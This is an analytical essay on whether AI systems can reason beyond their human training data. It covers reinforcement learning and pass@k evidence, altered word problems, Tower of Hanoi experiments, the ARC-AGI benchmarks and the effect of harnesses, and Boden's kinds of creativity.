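Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?*, a podcast episode with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, contrasts these programs with language models, which depend on human data and feedback. But the experiment is hard to repeat with text. Even the worst Go program can learn from its games, because a game between two random players still ends with a winner, whereas random tokens practically never form a proof or a working program. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ passages of only 100 tokens.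 A network that started from nothing would fail every attempt and so learn nothing. A Go program that plays itself also has an opponent of the right strength at every stage, but mathematics has no built-in supply of problems matched to a program's ability.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's new company is now scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia has invested in the company, and its page describes a plan, not results. If the plan works outside games, it would be much better evidence for Sutton's argument than any result in Go.

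### The era of experience and the supply of text

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict a generation of agents that will reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from experience. They want agents to operate continuously over long periods instead of in short conversations. These agents would act and observe directly in their surroundings. Their rewards would come from what happens there, such as a change in someone's resting heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of a proposed action. The agents might also reason in ways that people don't.

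Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, links the proposal to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that Silver and Sutton present as an early example. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more by trial and error with an automatic proof checker. The example fits Patel's view as well as Sutton's, because nearly all the data came from experience but the system started with human work.

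Part of their case is that human data are running out. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) summarises their view as being that progress from human data alone is slowing, and itself claims that developers have already exhausted the supply. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

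The corrected Chinchilla constants suggest that the shortage of text may matter less than it seems, because more ordinary text would lower the loss only slightly. At 10 trillion tokens, the part of the loss that comes from limited data is 2,085/(10¹³)^0.3658, or about 0.037. At 300 trillion it is about 0.011. Thirty times as much text would lower the loss by less than 0.03, compared with an irreducible loss of about 1.8. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, which saw at most about 500 billion tokens, and the formula doesn't measure the value of the rare passages that might teach a model the most.

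Silver and Sutton also argue that a system that only imitates can't find new theorems or scientific discoveries in its data, however much text it has, because people haven't written them down yet. Such a system might still reach them by combining what it has read, which is why the effect of reinforcement learning on language models is so important to this question.

### Measuring new reasoning with pass@k

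Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could take a model beyond what it learned from text, or it could make the model do more reliably what it could already do. A higher average score is compatible with either. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

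and the model's score is the average over all problems.

On a test of ten problems, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each one. After training, it might have a 90% chance on each of seven and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who needs an answer, but it can no longer solve three problems that the base model occasionally could. With about 60 or more attempts, the base model solves more problems.

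In a real experiment nobody knows p. Researchers take n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If k equals n, a problem simply counts as solved when any attempt was right, and luck has more influence. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has only a 63% chance of being counted as solved in 256 attempts.

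Guessing is a more serious difficulty. Answers in the American competition AIME, a common test for reasoning models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked such numbers at random would score 64% on pass@1024 without doing any mathematics. Scores at high values of k therefore mean little unless someone also checks the reasoning.

### The crossing in Yue and colleagues' experiments

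Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for a crossing of this kind. For mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights with versions of them that other groups had trained with checkable rewards. They gave both the same instructions, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and picture-based geometry, but the starting models for those tests had already had some further training.

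With one attempt per problem, the trained models were well ahead, but the base models caught up and passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

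To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the researchers removed the problems that a model could get right without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had a sound chain for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are much less likely there because a program has to pass every test.

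A trained model might also do worse at high k simply because its attempts resemble one another. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output more random until it varied as much as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still did better.

They then tried six reinforcement learning methods on a 7-billion-weight model, using 2,000 training problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table shows results for the method DeepSeek used for R1, on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

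| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These numbers don't fully support the researchers' claim that base models win on every benchmark. After 150 steps, the trained model and those from the other five methods are all slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500, even at 256 attempts. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, three of the six are level with the base model or a fraction of a point above it. A clear loss appears only with longer training. By step 450, the trained model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. It scored 42.5% at one attempt on those problems but 28.3% on the held-out ones, which suggests that it had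 partly memorised the training problems. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems too many times.

Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models. They found that a base model assigned its trained version's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical ones. This is suggestive, but they used only two AIME problems.

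Their explanation starts from the same contrast with Go. Almost every random text is worthless, so reinforcement learning on language needs a pretrained model to produce anything that can earn a reward. But starting from that model also limits the search, because attempts that differ greatly from its usual output are mostly nonsense, and training makes them rarer still. Distillation, which trains a model on chains of thought from a stronger one, had a different effect: a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains did much better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. On this evidence, the quickest way for a small model to get new reasoning was to imitate a better reasoner, which isn't what Sutton would have predicted.

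### Composed skills and longer training

Making a model more reliable at something it can already do may also enable it to do something new. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 2% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10¹⁷, so no feasible number of attempts would be enough. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, the chance rises to about 35%. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but in practice it can now complete a proof that it couldn't before.

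Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether models can learn to combine skills in this way. They invented functions that transform a string of letters, so that no solution could have been in the training text, and first taught a model what each function does. After reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another, the model could handle new pairs and longer chains than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The experiment controls for prior knowledge much better than any experiment with competition mathematics. But the skills were few and cleanly separated, and a model that has to prove a theorem must also work out which skills it needs.

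Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model past what its base model can do. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can. The team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. A penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, which the team periodically replaced with a newer one. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every time.

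The variety of tasks makes the over-practice seen in the Omni-MATH runs less likely. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a plain base model. Also, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and an occasional success is enough for training to begin. *ProRL* is therefore good evidence that training can turn negligible abilities into useful ones, but weaker evidence that the abilities were absent before.

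The order of the problems may matter too. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds "Beyond the Base Model", directly answering the question in the title of Yue and colleagues' paper. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training problems, usually from easier to harder. Like composition, it could help because a model that has mastered the easier problems will sometimes solve harder ones that previously earned it no reward.

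### Ring-Zero and the trillion-weight model

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to two base models from the same family, one with 104 billion weights and one with a trillion. Each uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token. The larger model learned faster and scored higher, reaching 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one was at 72% after 5,200.

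Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 and found that it rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy at one attempt kept climbing. They conclude that both sides of the dispute are right about different periods, with a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. The early rise contradicts a general rule that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. But unlike Yue and colleagues, Tang and colleagues don't describe checking the reasoning behind their results by hand. Some of the rise could also come from the base model learning to finish its answers and format them correctly.

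*Ring-Zero* presents its results as confirming the Bitter Lesson. With the smaller model, the researchers had needed a hand-designed reward to get it to organise its reasoning well and check its own work. They write that such designs became redundant at a trillion weights, because the model developed these habits without them. The larger model also tried several approaches to the same problem, wrote things like "brain fart" when it noticed a mistake, and guessed hurriedly when it seemed to be running out of space.

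Tang and colleagues support this claim only with selected examples. They don't report how often each habit appeared in the two models, or compare versions of the larger model trained with and without the special reward. Because their compute was limited, they ran all their controlled comparisons of training choices on the smaller model. Training the trillion-weight model also still involved a good deal of human design. The reward still included a check of the answer's layout. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the researchers retrained the base model on its successor's shortest correct solutions, with the redundant parts removed. They also raised the maximum answer length in stages.

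Even if the special reward was unnecessary, the experiment supports only part of what Sutton said in 2025. It suggests that scale can replace some human advice about how to reason, but the model still depends on human text for what it knows. Tang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "cannot magically invent" a concept or proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data, and they describe the pretrained model's knowledge as a rigid upper bound. They offer no experiment to support that limit. Testing it would mean removing a proof technique from the training text and seeing whether trial and error could find it again.

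## What flexible reasoning is, and how models do on unfamiliar problems

The pass@k experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They can't show how either version copes with problems unlike those in its training data. To find that out, researchers alter familiar problems or invent new ones, and they call success flexible reasoning. The phrase covers at least three abilities, each with its own test:

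- Robustness means that an answer stays right when irrelevant details change. Researchers test it by rewriting a familiar problem with other names and numbers, or by adding a remark that has no bearing on the answer.
- Composition means that a model can join steps it knows into longer chains than it has practised. The usual test is a puzzle that researchers can make longer without changing its rules.
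- Skill acquisition means that a model can learn a new kind of task from a few examples. Testing it requires tasks that nobody has published.

A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. A spreadsheet can add ten thousand numbers without error but can't learn a card game by watching two rounds. Many children can learn the game that way but still make mistakes in a long sum. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers and concluded that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviours rather than one ability. They also warn that a higher score may come from a better prompt, an added tool or the structure of a particular benchmark (a standard set of test problems).

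### Altered word problems

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but the answers had been online for three years, so the models might have memorised some of them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Every version required the same reasoning as the original.

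Most models did worse on the new versions, with drops ranging from almost nothing for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, to about 9% for one of the small models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some models scored over 12 percentage points higher on their best set of versions than on their worst, although a robust reasoner should do about equally well on all of them.

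Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models.

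Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Their results could also have milder explanations. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a pupil who has learned that school problems rarely contain a useless number might subtract the five kiwis too. The paper doesn't report how people score on the same questions, so it's hard to say how bad a 17.5% drop is.

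Those models are now old. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models, the newest from 2025, on problems that a program generates at random. Each task has so many possible versions (over 10¹⁵, by their count) that a model is very unlikely to have seen the same one in training. They report that models with over 90% on GSM8K get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But the chart behind this claim uses the hardest group of tasks, which includes Sudoku and logic puzzles and isn't equivalent to GSM8K's school arithmetic. The easy group is a closer match because it covers arithmetic, counting and comparison. On those tasks, GPT-4o scored 88% and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 97%, while the smallest Llama model scored 16%.

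The stronger models therefore handle new numbers well. But the generated tasks contain no misleading remarks, so they don't repeat the test that lowered scores the most in 2024.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may lie on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

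M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The rules and the method stay the same, so the puzzle seems well suited to testing composition.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). In one, the player swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. In another, the player restacks blocks into a required order, and in the last, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The researchers compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with ordinary language models, and used a simulator to check every move.

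On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every tower of five discs but almost none of ten. Two further results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had space left. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the full solution method, so finding the method was not the main difficulty.

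A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the language model Claude Opus, which he listed as first author. He later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its main objections were serious. One was that the models had run out of space to write out their answers. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that writing down one move takes about 12 tokens, so this objection is easy to check. The last three columns of the table show a related difficulty by giving the chance of getting every move right at a given accuracy per move, if errors are independent.

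| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 372 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 393,204 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens in the Apple experiment, so it could not have written out the answer for 13 or more discs. But it also failed with ten discs, where the answer takes about 12,000 tokens, or 25,000 if the model first lists all the moves in its chain of thought. The limit makes the results for the largest towers meaningless, but it does not explain why the collapse began with smaller ones.

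The accuracy columns show that a model that gets 99% of moves right solves most five-disc towers and almost no eight-disc ones. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sharp collapse, even if the model doesn't stop reasoning at any particular size. This is still a weakness in carrying out long procedures reliably, since people who solve such puzzles can look at the board and correct a slip.

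Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river crossings have no solution. In Apple's version, each actor has an agent and may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the researchers still counted these cases as failures by the models. However, Claude had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

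Finally, the reply reported that several models could write a short program that prints the full solution for 15 discs. That is weak evidence of composition, because the program appears in many programming textbooks. Failing the original test is also weak evidence against composition, because that test mostly measures how long a model can go without making a mistake. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with invented string functions tests composition more directly than either.

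### Reruns and the effect of tools

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the Apple tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that output length was no longer a problem, but the models still began to fail at around eight discs. When the researchers restricted the river crossings to solvable cases, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that many pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, and repeating a short routine with such a boat gets everyone across. Still, the rerun shows that the river-crossing results in *The Illusion of Thinking* depended heavily on which cases the Apple researchers chose.

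Because of this dispute, Srivastava and colleagues left out of their benchmark any problem whose answer would not fit within a model's output limit. Performance still collapsed as the problems grew. Most openly available models could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to five discs but failed completely at six or more, even though the six-disc answer takes only 63 moves, or about 750 tokens. Sudoku accuracy fell from 80–90% on four-by-four grids to under 10% on the usual nine-by-nine.

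They attribute these collapses to a lack of systematic bookkeeping and backtracking (returning to an earlier point after a dead end). Their error analysis also fits the simpler explanation. On towers of seven discs, which need 127 moves, ordinary models went wrong at about move 23 and reasoning models at about move 89. An error rate of roughly 1% per move would produce the reasoning models' figure. The reasoning models tried to correct themselves, but their corrections introduced new errors 87.6% of the time, so they couldn't rely on checking their work.

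Longer problems weren't always harder. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 77% as the number of points rose from 12 to 40. The researchers call the problems in their hard group computationally intractable, but some of them aren't. Computers can quickly find the best order for multiplying a chain of matrices, for instance, and the logic problems with eight true-or-false variables have only 256 combinations to check. The length of the calculation that a model must carry out without a mistake seems to explain the results better than the problem's theoretical difficulty.

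A model that can run code can write a ten-line program to make all 32,767 moves instead of working through them itself. Without tools, overall accuracy on BeyondBench fell by 17% for GPT-5, by 16% for GPT-5-mini and by 44% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three. These models' scores in the main results table include tool use, so GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard tasks, 72% to 56%, may come partly from the tools.

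Whether a model should be allowed tools depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of what a network can calculate unaided should exclude them. But a mathematician who writes a program for a tedious case analysis has still solved the problem, and choosing the right program is part of reasoning. With tools, the test of composition becomes a test of whether the model can describe the procedure correctly, and for the Tower of Hanoi it can do so from memory.

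### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task says little about intelligence. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With some weights left out, his formula is

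intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Chollet measures the three quantities against the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information the learner has before starting the task. Experience is the relevant information it gains from examples or practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples.

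Suppose two learners end up equally good at a task and would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. Both began with priors of 0.4. The first saw a few examples (experience of 0.1) and had to work out much of the rest (generalisation difficulty of 0.5), so its score is 0.5/(0.4 + 0.1) = 1. The second practised on thousands of problems that closely resembled the test (experience of 0.5, generalisation difficulty of 0.1), so its score is 0.1/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.11.

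Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. It is also hard to apply to language models because everything a model learned in pretraining counts as a prior, and nobody knows how much of that knowledge is relevant to a new task. Chollet's practical solution was to design tasks on which knowledge from a wide range of text should help little.

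### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

These tasks became the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A language model receives the grids as digits. In this example from the public training tasks, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

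```
Input            Output
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0 0      0 0 3 0 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0      0 3 4 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 3 0      0 0 3 4 3 0
0 0 0 3 0 0      0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The rule is to use yellow to fill every area enclosed by green. This pair also fits a narrower rule, that a black square turns yellow if it has green on all four sides, but other pairs in the task rule that out because they contain larger enclosed areas. The solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number, and inside and outside, which people acquire very early in life.

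According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Language models without a long chain of thought did badly for years. GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, despite being vastly larger than the models of 2019. In December of that year, an early version of o3 reached 87.5% with a very large amount of compute per task. Scores on this benchmark had improved little with more pretraining, but they improved a great deal with reinforcement learning and long chains of thought.

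The foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its tasks have the same format but often combine several rules, or make a rule depend on context. Between two and ten members of the public, with no special training, attempted each task, and at least two solved it. The foundation selected the tasks partly on the basis of these results, so they don't show that a typical person can solve every task.

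When ARC-AGI-2 launched, the best reasoning models solved only a few percent of its tasks. ARC Prize reported that by the end of 2025, the winner of a public competition had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20. In July 2026, about 16 months after the launch, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

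### ARC-AGI-3 and learning by acting

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. This is closer to what Sutton means by experience, because the player gets information only by acting, though the model's weights don't change while it plays.

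The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, and a player that needs more actions loses marks. At launch the foundation squared the ratio of the baseline to the player's count, so a model that took ten times as many actions as the baseline got 1% for that level. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved half the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that an average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

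The best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a later review of 160 recorded games, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, ARC Prize verified a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

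In the second set-up, with its reasoning effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human baseline came from the foundation's tests of about 500 members of the public. The foundation found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. It had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they learned to finish the games.

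Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It developed a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. These notes are better evidence of its method than a chain of thought usually is, because in the standard set-up they are what the model keeps of its own thinking from one action to the next.

### What a harness adds

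The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts at a task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the issue in July, after the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part.

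OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it uses standard settings, without features specific to one provider, to keep comparisons fair.

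The foundation now reports both kinds of result. In its Provider Adapter harness, a model can use the memory features that its developer designed for it. The results for Astra on the private games were as follows, with the cost of each full run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
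| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in TNW's own coverage, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score comes from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

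But the title of TNW's article goes too far. The adapter lets the model remember what it has already worked out, as the human testers could. It contains no information about the games and doesn't choose any actions. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a similar memory and got 38.3%, though on the public games. Most of Astra's success must therefore come from the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions researchers who attribute the record to heavy prompt optimisation, but the foundation's description of the adapter mentions only the preserved reasoning and the compaction.

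The standard score still shows that Astra is much worse at deciding what to write down for later than at using its full record. The foundation believes that a future AGI should solve the games under the standard conditions too. A person with no memory except a notepad would presumably also do worse, but the foundation hasn't tested people that way.

Other harnesses add much more. Agno, a company that makes software for building AI agents, published its own results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. They can be set beside OpenAI's:

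| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| standard harness | 13.3% |
| preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Agno's harness, "cold" run | 96.2% |
| Agno's harness, three "warm" runs with notes from earlier play | 94.8% to 100% |

The cold run is remarkable if it holds up, since the model is the same in every row. But Agno's developers could study the public games while they designed the harness, so the score may partly reflect their understanding of those games. The warm runs don't measure how a model learns an unfamiliar game, because the notes count as additional priors in Chollet's formula. The notes can also help a different model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.4% in a run that began with material from GPT-5.6.

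A better memory is a general method, so the gain from it doesn't count against Sutton's argument. A harness with strategies for particular games would be the kind of built-in knowledge that he expects to lose its value as models improve. In a further experiment, ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, and Astra wrote such strategies itself. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

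### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to describe Astra as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's games cover a narrow range of skills. They follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, and each has a definite goal. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and tasks nobody has clearly defined.

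Before anyone approached a full score, the foundation announced that solving ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, so it can't be accused of changing the standard afterwards. But if a high score never counts as evidence of general intelligence, a low score is weaker evidence of its absence. Each version of the benchmark was meant to capture something that people find easy and machines find hard, and models succeeded at each one sooner than the last. It is more reasonable to conclude that the ability to acquire skills comes in degrees, and that Astra has a lot of it in small worlds with fixed rules.

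### Contamination, targeted training and cost

The simplest objection to these scores is contamination, where the test problems or their answers were in the training data. This objection is fairly weak for ARC. The foundation reports record scores only on tasks it hasn't published, and *ARC Prize 2025* describes one of its sets as fully private. The set it uses for most commercial models is only semi-private, because the tasks have to pass through the developers' servers. A developer could keep them, but nobody has presented evidence that one did.

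A more serious possibility is that developers train models on large numbers of similar tasks. They could generate a million coloured grids or simple games without seeing any of the private ones. In 2025, ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits in an ARC-AGI-2 task by the right ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the format. By Chollet's definition, practice on similar tasks raises skill without raising intelligence, because it adds to what the learner brings to the test.

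Developers disclose too little about their training to settle how much this matters. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for than its predecessors, because each game has its own mechanics and the public set has only 25 games. Part of the improvement also can't be due to training, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled through changes to its memory alone. But the best score in the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, and either broader ability or practice on similar games could explain that. A test in a quite different format, announced only after the models taking it were finished, would help distinguish the two explanations. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test when it launched, and the models of the time failed it.

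Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out compute, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, on the view that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. Astra's best run cost $18,817. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed, so the same money would have paid for between 1,000 and 1,500 human attempts. The difference is far greater if only the players' energy use is counted, since ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

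High cost would be a strong objection if the model had found its answers by trying huge numbers of possibilities. Astra took few actions, which is evidence against trial and error in the games themselves, though it may have considered many possibilities in its private reasoning. Its better runs were often cheaper, too. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third as long, because it didn't have to keep working out what it had already learned.

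## Creativity and open-ended discovery

The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles and games knew the solutions before any model tried them, but researchers looking for a new theorem or enzyme start without a known answer. They may also have to choose the question, and may find that it has no good answer. The debate over whether language models can do this work is largely about creativity.

Most definitions of creativity require both novelty and value, so neither a random string of letters nor a copy of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would count as creative. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has been creative in the first sense. It is hard to establish whether a language model has been creative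 even in that sense, because outsiders rarely know what its training text contained.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. One of them, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas that don't usually go together. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer connects "shoes" and "spies", which otherwise have little to do with each other.

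Exploratory creativity means finding new things within a set of rules. Examples include composing a chess problem, plotting a murder mystery, and working out an unnoticed consequence of an accepted theory in physics.

Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Euclid's geometry assumes in effect that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on it. In the nineteenth century János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky replaced this assumption and developed a geometry in which there are many such parallels. Nobody could have reached their results by exploring Euclid's system, because the results contradict it.

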